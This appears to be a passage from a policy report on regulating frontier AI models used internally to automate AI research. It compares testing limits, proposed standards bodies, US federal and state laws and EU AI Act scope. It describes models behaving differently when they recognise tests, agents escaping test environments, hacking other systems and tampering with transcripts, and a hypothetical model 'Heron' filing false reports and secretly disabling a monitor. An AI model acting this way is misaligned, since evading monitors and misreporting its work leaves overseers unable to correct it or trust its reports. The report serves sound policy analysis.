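Even a fair test may be too small to detect rare failures. If Heron completes 500 test tasks without a false report, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence limit. At that rate, a company that gave Heron 100,000 tasks a day would get about 600 false reports daily. If Heron completed 5,000 test tasks without a false report, the upper limit would fall to about 0.06 percent, or 60 a day, but the testing would take ten times as much work.

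More tasks don't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose Heron files a false report on 1 percent of the tasks it takes to be real and on none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 percent of the test tasks, the measured rate will be about 0.2 percent however many tasks the laboratory uses. This concern is realistic, because in 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it thought it was being tested.

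Testers can make the tasks more realistic, perhaps by copying them from the company's own records. They can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised the test, although these methods are still immature. Comparing test results with monitoring of the model's real work inside the company would be a useful check. A large difference would suggest that the test was misleading, but agreement would be weaker evidence that the test was accurate, since a model could also hide its behaviour from the monitors.

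A model can also gain abilities after the test if the company gives it better tools, lets it work for longer or trains it further. Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor would have to send a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that new abilities or material changes had invalidated an earlier finding. The government could also order an extra assessment at any time. Both provisions depend on somebody noticing that the model has changed.

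Continuous updates make this harder. If a law requires a new test whenever a model is 5 percent better than its predecessor, a company could release ten updates that each improve the model by 2 percent without triggering a test. The final version would be about 22 percent better than the original. Anthropic's framework has a similar problem, because it would require a new system card (a published account of tests and results) only when a model is materially more capable than anything the company has already deployed. The accumulated change would eventually show up in the six-monthly reports, but a simpler solution is to compare each update with the last version that was fully tested.

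Tests at regular intervals work best when progress is steady. In Chan and colleagues' worked example of an intelligence explosion, AI eventually makes a year's progress in about five weeks, so a six-monthly report would cover roughly five years of progress at today's rate. Anthropic accepts that reports may need to become more frequent if AI development accelerates, but doesn't say in its framework how a regulator would decide when.

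A safety margin can make up for some of the delay. At the 131-day doubling time that METR measured, the length of task that AI can complete grows about 2.6-fold in six months. If models became dangerous when they could complete 100-hour tasks, a regulator who tested them every six months would have to act when they could complete tasks of about 38 hours. If progress became twice as fast, that threshold would fall to under 15 hours. Models at these thresholds might be far from dangerous, and companies would reasonably complain about restrictions on harmless models. More frequent tests would allow a smaller margin.

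Testing before internal use would do the most to prevent a dangerous model from influencing its successor, but it would also be the hardest to organise. Companies train many versions of a model that they never release, and government testers who struggle to keep up with public releases could not examine them all. Researchers also have to use a model a little to find out whether it works. A workable rule might let a small group try a new model on isolated computers, and require an outside test before the model could change training code or be used across the company. OpenAI's evaluation of Astra before "broader internal deployment" follows a similar sequence, though the company decides what counts as broader.

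## Common safety standards and who should write them

A safety test is of limited use until somebody decides which result counts as a failure. At present, each company decides this for itself. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one. Most people who want a common standard agree on roughly what it should contain but disagree about who should write it.

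### What separate frameworks leave open

Suppose Heron's developer rates it a moderate risk, while a rival using its own framework would rate the same model a high risk. Neither company has broken a rule, because each wrote its own rules. With a shared scale of hazard levels, every company would give the same abilities the same rating.

The rating matters only if it determines the safeguards. Two companies might agree that Heron belongs at the third level, but one might have a person read every change Heron makes to training code while the other checks a sample once a quarter. A common standard would set minimum safeguards for each level, so a company couldn't get ahead of its competitors by choosing weaker ones.

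Test results are also hard to compare. Suppose two companies each have a model with a 20 percent chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. The first company allows one attempt per task and reports a success rate of about 20 percent. The second allows ten, counts the task as completed if any attempt works, and reports about 89 percent (1 − 0.8^10, if the attempts are independent). Both figures are accurate, but a reader who saw only the percentages would think the second company's model was far more dangerous.

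Common standards also need shared definitions. If each company decides for itself whether "deployment" includes internal use, it can change what it has promised without rewording the promise.

A common standard also has the disadvantage that if it is wrong, every company makes the same mistake, whereas if one company sets its own level badly, others may do better and expose the error. A standard for a fast-moving technology therefore has to be easy to correct, and the proposals differ on this almost as much as on who should write the standard.

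### An industry body under federal supervision

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes and enforces rules for Wall Street and licenses the people who work there. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency.

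AI companies would likewise pay for the new body. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026), it would write benchmarks for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and test whether users can get around a model's safeguards. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* reports that the plan includes foreign and open models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) explains that companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Heron would already have been working on its successor for months by then.

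The comparison with FINRA is also incomplete because FINRA's power depends on compulsory membership. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, so expulsion can end a business. A company that joined an AI standards body by choice could leave after a bad result. Congress would have to make membership compulsory before the body could punish its members as FINRA does.

An industry body can draft rules faster than a legislature, but government supervision adds delay. After the SEC publishes a FINRA proposal, it generally has 45 days to approve the rule or begin a longer review, which can run to day 240. If AI standards followed the same timetable and the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 131 days, that length would grow about 1.3-fold in 45 days and 3.6-fold in 240.

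Other executives praised the idea, including Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (Peers, *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year, but in mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing whether to create one (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

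According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis and Amodei both want national rules for a small number of very capable models, but they disagree mainly because Amodei wants a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opens. Elon Musk has suggested instead that American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find flaws, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them, and each company would have to let its competitors examine an unreleased product.

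### Hazard levels set by government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal that names no author, would have the government write the levels, through NIST working with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. They would have six months to publish a scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would have to test it against real incidents first.

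The proposal borrows from two systems. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far an accident could spread it. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, to 4, for viruses such as Ebola, and each level adds precautions to the one below. In both systems, people can determine most of the danger before they start, from the amount of material or the type of microbe.

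AI is harder to classify, because a company has to train and test a model to find out what it can do, and the tests can miss things. Although the levels would be easy to write down, it would be difficult to decide which one a given model belongs in. The six-month deadline applies to the first edition, and the proposal sets no timetable for later ones.

Federal examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards. The proposal is less clear about penalties. It says companies could face civil liability for harm that results when they knowingly hide serious risks, recklessly ignore warning signs or misrepresent their systems, but it says this in the part about military and intelligence uses. A company that hid nothing but whose commercial model lacked the safeguards for its level might not face any penalty. The list of hazards also omits automated AI research, so to cover it, the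 agencies would have to treat it as a route to loss of control.

In a related plan, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes that the federal government set binding standards for what each developer's framework must contain and revise them periodically, drawing on industry practice, its own technical analysis and independent experts. Government examiners would check compliance. Private verifiers could help later, once a market for them existed that could resist capture by the companies.

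Sen. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has called for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026). Senate negotiators have separately drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to a September report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

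### Licensed private verifiers

California legislators have proposed that the state supervise private certifiers of AI models and leave most of the technical detail to them. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify models, each using its own approved plan for reducing risk. A developer with a certified model would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Companies that didn't want this defence could have ignored the bill, which relied more on reward than on punishment.

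AB 1405, a narrower bill from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. Such a register could help exclude bad auditors, but auditors would still need a standard to audit against.

The federal FRONTIER Act makes private verification compulsory for the largest developers. Each developer writes its own framework, and a licensed verifier judges whether the framework and the company's practices achieve "acceptable levels" of protection against catastrophe. In effect, the verifiers would write much of the standard through these judgments. This is the quickest of the compulsory designs to update, because verifiers could change the standard with every assessment without waiting for Congress or a federal agency.

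The same freedom could lower the standard. Suppose four verifiers would insist that a person read every change Heron makes to training code, and a fifth would accept a 10 percent sample. If Heron's developer can choose its verifier, the fifth effectively sets the standard, and the other four will notice that being stricter is losing them business. Rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to grade the banks' own mortgage securities.

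The bill's sponsors seem aware of the problem. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would have to report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry. The reports might reveal falling standards after a year or two, but they wouldn't stop a company from using a lenient verifier in the meantime. A minimum standard written by the government would address the problem more directly.

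Companies would face penalties for some breaches. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day alongside the bill's reporting duties. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who had opted in could enforce them.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The only one of these arrangements already in operation is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

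- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The original document had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies made a softer commitment on the board committees, which they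 "will aim" to convene by the same date, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Under these deadlines, the auditors could arrive a month before the minimum standards they are supposed to check are in place. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The standards are internal, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different sets of rules. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish shared standards and best practices, and those meetings could eventually produce common rules.

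Nobody can punish a company that misses one of the Accord's deadlines. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The Accord's text mentions possible later laws or regulations.

Still, the Accord has two advantages over the more ambitious plans. It went from signature to dated commitments in about nine weeks, while the FRONTIER Act spent at least its first two months in committee. The Accord's first layer also applies during training, earlier than Hassabis's 30 days before release. If the companies also treat internal use as deployment, the controls would cover Heron's work on its successor.

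| Model | Who writes | Who checks | Who can punish | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's industry body | The body, under federal supervision | The body, with voluntary access at first | Nobody, until Congress makes membership compulsory | Weeks to months, if a supervisor approves each rule as the SEC does |
| Government hazard levels | NIST, the national laboratories, and the security and health agencies | Federal examiners | Courts and government, mainly in defence work | Six months for the first edition; no timetable after that |
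| California's SB 813, as introduced | Private organisations, with the attorney general's approval | The same organisations | The attorney general can withdraw an organisation's status; a developer loses only a legal defence | When an organisation revises its plan |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, subject to the verifier's judgment | A licensed verifier that the developer chooses | US and state attorneys general; the Commerce Secretary in an emergency | With each assessment |
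| White House Accord | Each company | Its own team, a hired auditor and a board committee | Nobody | Whenever the companies choose |

### Whether companies want rules they already meet

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Critics of the AI companies suspect an early form of it, in which companies ask for rules that match what they already do. Such rules would require little change from the companies and could make stricter ones seem unnecessary.

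State legislation provides some evidence for this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed to gain support, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This doesn't prove that the companies wrote the laws, since legislators may have copied existing practice because they knew it was feasible. Either way, leading companies could already comply with most of what passed.

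The Accord also fits this pattern. Four of its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had already given an outside evaluator, METR, access to internal models earlier in 2026.

In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory and enforceable standards. They also asked for independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment. Part of their argument was that companies haven't been fully open about incidents with unreleased models, and that outsiders can't tell whether companies follow even their own commitments. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, makes the related point that AI companies' decisions need to serve the public interest.

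If companies break their own commitments, a law that only copied those commitments would be worth having, because someone could enforce it. So the objection that companies already meet a rule is weaker than it sounds, at least until an outsider has checked that they do.

The charge also oversimplifies some of the companies' requests. Anthropic wants the government to have the option of banning deployment. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for a discussion about whether to prohibit the most dangerous capabilities altogether. It also calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and no company can be sure that its future models would pass.

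A large company might still prefer strict rules if they hurt its competitors more. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* acknowledges this danger and asks policymakers not to lock today's industry structure into law. The revenue thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and in Anthropic's plan reduce the problem by exempting small companies, but they would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model.

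It is better to judge a proposed standard by whether it would have changed what a company did in a known case. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the Accord, an independent board committee should have heard about warnings like these. That might have helped if the internal team had passed them on and the directors had been willing to overrule the executives. A binding standard requiring isolation for such tests would have depended less on the team and the directors.

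### What only insiders know

The companies' best reply is that nobody else knows enough to write the rules. The most relevant experience is inside the laboratories, and much of the necessary science doesn't exist yet. In its markup of OpenAI's federal plan, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are no established metrics for RSI or loss of control and no certified assessors. It expects both to take years to develop. Officials who wrote a detailed standard without the companies could easily require a meaningless measurement.

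This reply is much more convincing for automated AI research than for weapons. Governments have classified information about weapons that companies lack, but almost all automated AI research happens inside a few companies, so outsiders can't easily work out which agent permissions are dangerous or which parts of a training pipeline a model could alter unnoticed.

But knowing how to measure a risk doesn't entitle a company to decide how much of it other people should bear. Heron's engineers are probably the best people to say how to count its false reports and which experiments those reports would spoil. Their employer, though, has a conflict of interest in deciding whether 3 in 500 is tolerable, because it gains from a quick launch while much of the harm from a flawed successor might fall on people outside the company.

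Microsoft proposes that governments build on practices already emerging in industry and involve industry experts from the start, but keep authority over the requirements. ARI's plan also uses industry practice as an input. This arrangement seems the most sensible, though it can fail if officials know so little that they have to accept whatever the experts propose. To prevent that, a government needs some technical staff of its own to rerun a company's tests and challenge its conclusions.

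Writing the standards in public would also help. In August 2026 the White House gave a few technology companies an outline of its voluntary process for reviewing frontier models. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the details were still unpublished in September, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain them. Some test questions have to stay secret so that developers can't train models on the answers, but there is less reason to hide who chose the pass mark and what they considered.

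Even a perfect standard needs someone to enforce it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. Bogen also wants measurement standards, a way to tell affected people about failed checks, mandatory fixes and a clear division of responsibilities.

### Whether federal rules should displace state laws

A federal standard could add to state laws or replace them. Replacing them, which lawyers call preemption, has been one of the main obstacles to a national AI law.

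In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Forty state attorneys general and 260 state legislators opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Congress Must Create Workable National Framework*. Not all AI companies supported it either. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called it "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

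The Trump administration has kept trying to override state AI laws. In January 2026 it set up a task force to challenge them in court, and it later asked Congress to replace them with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the Framework Does–and Does Not Do* names SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, as a possible target. The Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but in return it would let the government block unsafe models.

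Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law must preempt state laws to do any good. Londono thinks earlier digital technologies showed that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. This argument is strongest where state rules conflict. A company can meet two states' different deadlines for the same report by filing by the earlier one. But if the states defined hazard levels differently, the company might have to test the same model twice and explain why it was level 2 in one state and level 3 in the other.

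Frontier safety laws have so far had much in common. CSIS found the same four measures recurring in state and international legislation, including a duty to adopt and update a safety framework. The case for preemption may be stronger for future standards that set numerical levels than for existing disclosure laws.

The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. ARI signed that letter, but its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* is slightly more flexible. Its proposal would guarantee states the freedom to regulate outside cybersecurity, loss of control, and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, which implies that federal rules could take precedence within those areas. Companies that followed the federal rules could still be sued under state law. States would keep all their present authority until Congress had enacted and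 implemented a strong framework.

The word "implemented" matters because Congress can cancel state laws on the day a bill takes effect, whereas federal agencies might need years to develop the tests and license the assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology identifies preemption before federal standards are ready as the real hazard in OpenAI's plan. If preemption began in January 2027 and the first federal standards arrived two years later, frontier companies would spend those two years under neither set of rules, around when Clark expects AI to become able to build its own successor. Congress could avoid the gap by letting each state requirement lapse only when a federal replacement is in force.

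## What the law already makes companies disclose about internal use

The main American rules that make frontier companies tell a government about models they use internally are state laws, so they would be lost if Congress overrode state AI laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act and its Code of Practice may also cover internal use, though lawyers disagree about the extent.

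Legislators designed these laws mainly around the release of a product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces most of the laws' weaknesses to this focus. When a company releases a model, regulators can learn about it from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, even if the company discloses very little. Regulators lack these sources for a model that stays inside the company. Such a model may also have fewer safeguards than a public one, because companies often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request.

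### California's SB 53

Most of SB 53's duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mentions internal use several times but never mentions automated AI research.

Every large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so the state can enforce whatever a company promises in its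 framework about internal use.

The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it gives the office in writing. The summaries are confidential. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, amendments removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections.

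"Catastrophic risk" covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A model that designs its successor is outside this definition unless the company thinks that work could plausibly lead to one of those harms, so a company that reasonably thought it implausible could leave automated research out of its summaries.

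SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on a new model when it "deploys" the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A company that uses a new model only internally doesn't have to publish one.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual injury or catastrophic harm, so the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury. The fourth kind is the most relevant to automated research. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring or controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

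The Hugging Face break-in shows how much judgment it takes to decide whether an incident must be reported. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. That looks like deception aimed at the developer, and the test was meant to measure hacking ability rather than deception. But OpenAI could argue that the episode hadn't made a catastrophe materially more likely. If that were true, the law would not require a report.

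An employee who disagreed with such a judgment could go to the state attorney general, but SB 53's own whistleblower protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining engineer who noticed the invented model Heron rewriting its monitoring code would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to file a report, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk and breaching the company's own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

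GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Kwon and Casper find little provision for verification in the statute. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, but the law gives it no independent technical means of checking them against the underlying test results. The attorney general could challenge a false summary but would first need a reason to suspect it.

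### New York and Illinois

Kwon and Casper find that the RAISE Act's provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's. Large developers must cover internal use in their published frameworks and send the state confidential summaries every quarter. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers.

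New York also requires large developers to register with an office in its Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years. California has no register, so officials there have to work out which companies the law covers. They can easily identify Anthropic or OpenAI, but it would be harder to identify, say, a hedge fund that trained a very large model for its own use and never told anyone.

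New York's law is weaker in other respects. It has no whistleblower protections like California's, and it applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". A company could try to keep an internal model out of New York, although a single engineer using it from a Manhattan office might bring it under the law.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits could provide some of the checking that the California and New York laws lack, if auditors examine internal models as well as released ones.

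### How a company can comply and reveal little

Neither California nor New York defines "extensively". The word could refer to how many people use a model, how long they use it, how many other systems it connects to or how much the company relies on its work. If only twelve researchers use Heron but it writes 85 percent of the training code, its use is extensive by the last measure but not by the first. The company can decide which measure to apply. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that it is hard to draw a precise line, because the same use of a model can be both research and routine work, and that a badly placed line could burden harmless experiments.

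Internal models also change without any obvious moment for a new assessment. Customers want a public model to stay stable, but a company can retrain an internal one every day, connect it to new tools or split it into several variants. Under both state laws, a company must explain when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, but it can write the criteria itself. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then modifies daily in February. By March the model may be far more capable, even though the company considered each change too small to report.

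The next quarterly summary might not reveal this. California's law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that had made no new assessment since January could argue it had nothing new to summarise. Even a new summary would not have to include the test results.

Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem. To decide whether a law applies, a regulator needs to know how much computing power a company used, what the model can do and how staff use it. But the regulator can often demand this information only after establishing that the law applies. New York's register partly solves this by identifying the companies, but it doesn't identify their internal models.

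Regulators need regular information as well as incident reports, because incident reports describe failures and leave out the ordinary work that came before. A regulator who doesn't know how a company normally operates will find it hard to recognise when something is unusual. Kwon and Casper contrast this with the oversight of nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and of medicines, for which companies must submit detailed trial protocols before testing begins.

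### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems, which combine one or more models with other components, such as an interface and tools. The Act applies to companies that place systems on the EU market or put them into service, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, however, the Act's scope clause mentions only placing them on the market. The Act therefore seems to cover an internal coding agent but not the model inside it.

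Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines the arguments on both sides and considers the question open. The case against coverage rests mainly on three passages:

- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service".
- The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".
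- Recital 97, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the Act, says the duties for models should not apply to a company's own model in "purely internal processes" that it doesn't need for "providing a product or a service" to others, as long as people's rights are unaffected.

On this reading, Heron could work on its successors for years without any duty arising, provided the company never sold it.

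The counter-reading is that the exemption in Article 2(8) ends once staff in the EU use Heron. Heron can't write training code or launch experiments without tools, permissions and access to computers, so the company has to build it into a system. When staff in the EU use that system, the company has arguably put it into service for its own use. Recital 97 says that a model inside such a system "should be considered to be placed on the market". Article 2(8) exempts work done on a model before it goes into service, so it would not cover research done with Heron afterwards.

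Kwon and Casper largely agree and think most models in operational use inside companies would be covered this way. Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be odd, since the Act would then cover weak, specialised models used internally but exempt more capable general-purpose ones. The European Commission's guidelines also list using a model for "internal processes" as an example of placing it on the market.

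A company might instead rely on Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models that it develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". But Recital 25 treats "product-oriented research" separately, and Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to tell the two apart. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance per year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, the exemption would probably cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, but it would not cover a model that improves the training process for the company's next product.

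The analogy has limits. Scale can't be decisive, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous yet purely scientific. The purpose of research can also be unclear, because a general discovery about how models learn may later be used commercially. Heron is a fairly easy case, though, because it is a general-purpose model that the company is using to build something to sell.

The company's best argument probably rests on the sentence in Recital 97 about purely internal processes. The company could say that none of its current products depends on Heron. The reply is that the successor will be a product, and that Heron is hard to call inessential when it writes most of the successor's training code. A court would have to decide whether "providing a product" includes one that doesn't exist yet.

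A company might also avoid the Act's requirements by keeping Heron on American servers and away from its European staff. Because the Act covers systems abroad whose output people use in the EU, the company might have to keep Heron's research results from those staff too.

### What the Code of Practice would add

The Code of Practice comes closest of the rules compared here to requiring reports on recursive self-improvement. It lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" as a source of systemic risk, and signatories must evaluate covered models for them. Signatories must also give the EU AI Office a Model Report describing how they have used the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", and outlining how they intend to develop it further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

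But the Model Report is due only when a company places a model on the market. For other models, Kwon and Casper note, the AI Office mainly sees the company's general safety framework and reports of any serious incidents. Whether the Code's most useful provisions apply to internal models therefore depends on how the dispute about scope is resolved.

Even for a model clearly covered, the company has a good deal of discretion over when to update the report. It must do so when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because the model has new tools or more computing power to run on. But the company judges which changes are material, so a series of small ones could go unreported here too.

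The European penalties are much larger than those in the American states. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. For a company with $20 billion in global revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

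### The Commission's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The research exemption may soon get its first real test. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the Commission had asked both companies by mid-October 2026 how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

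Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such testing outside the Act. Article 2(8) explicitly mentions testing, so the argument is stronger here than it would be for a model doing months of routine work. It is weaker for a model already on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in, was already available in the EU, the testing took place after its release, and the Code's duties to manage risk continue throughout a model's life. The Commission could then pursue OpenAI over Sol without deciding whether the Act covers the unreleased model that was also involved.

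The inquiries might therefore not settle whether the Act covers a model like Heron. If the Commission established that the Act covers even the testing of unreleased models, a company could hardly claim that six months of productive internal work was exempt. If the Commission lost on that point, it could still argue that the Act covers internal work, because that argument depends on the company having already put the model into service.

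### California's proposal to require automation levels

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order responded to alarm over rogue AI incidents and revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The California Government Operations Agency delivered its recommendations on November 16 in a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

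According to Pistillo and colleagues, the agency recommends requiring companies to report automation levels (AL0 to AL5), much as Anthropic has done voluntarily. No American law in force or about to take effect is known to require such figures, so the requirement would be a substantial change.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises this part more loosely, as "transparency into automated AI R&D and RSI". It adds that the state should set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The report also recommends powers to shut down dangerous models and to cap recursive self-improvement.

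California has taken some steps towards independent checks. Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which deals with private verifiers, on September 9. He has also signed AB 1405, which creates a register of auditors. His office still presents mandatory third-party oversight as a new recommendation, which suggests that neither law requires it.

The legislature would have to pass a new law to make companies report any automation figures to the state. SB 53 requires an annual review from January 2027, but the review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

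If California copied Anthropic's format of reporting company-wide percentages, companies could comply without revealing whether AI already led some lines of research from start to finish.

### Six months of work on a successor

Suppose Heron's developer has revenue above $500 million and offices in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Dublin, and has signed the EU Code. On January 1, 2027, it gives Heron to its research staff in all four offices, and for six months Heron writes the training code for its successor. On March 10 the company discovers that Heron has been switching off a monitor and hiding the fact. It puts the successor on sale worldwide on July 1 but never releases Heron.

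**California.** The company's published framework should already explain how it handles internal use in general. The decision to use Heron extensively should prompt a review of the risk assessments, but the company doesn't have to send that review to anyone. The Office of Emergency Services would first learn about Heron from a confidential summary around the end of March, and would receive another around the end of June. If the company had chosen a six-month schedule, the first summary might arrive just as the successor went on sale. On either schedule, the company would have to cover catastrophic risk in the summary but might not disclose that Heron was building a new model.

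The company would have until March 25 to report the disabled monitor, if it accepted that the behaviour had materially increased catastrophic risk. By July 1 it would have to publish a report on the successor, including its release date, supported languages, intended uses and summaries of its risk assessments. The company wouldn't have to state in the report who or what wrote the training code, so the public might never learn that Heron existed.

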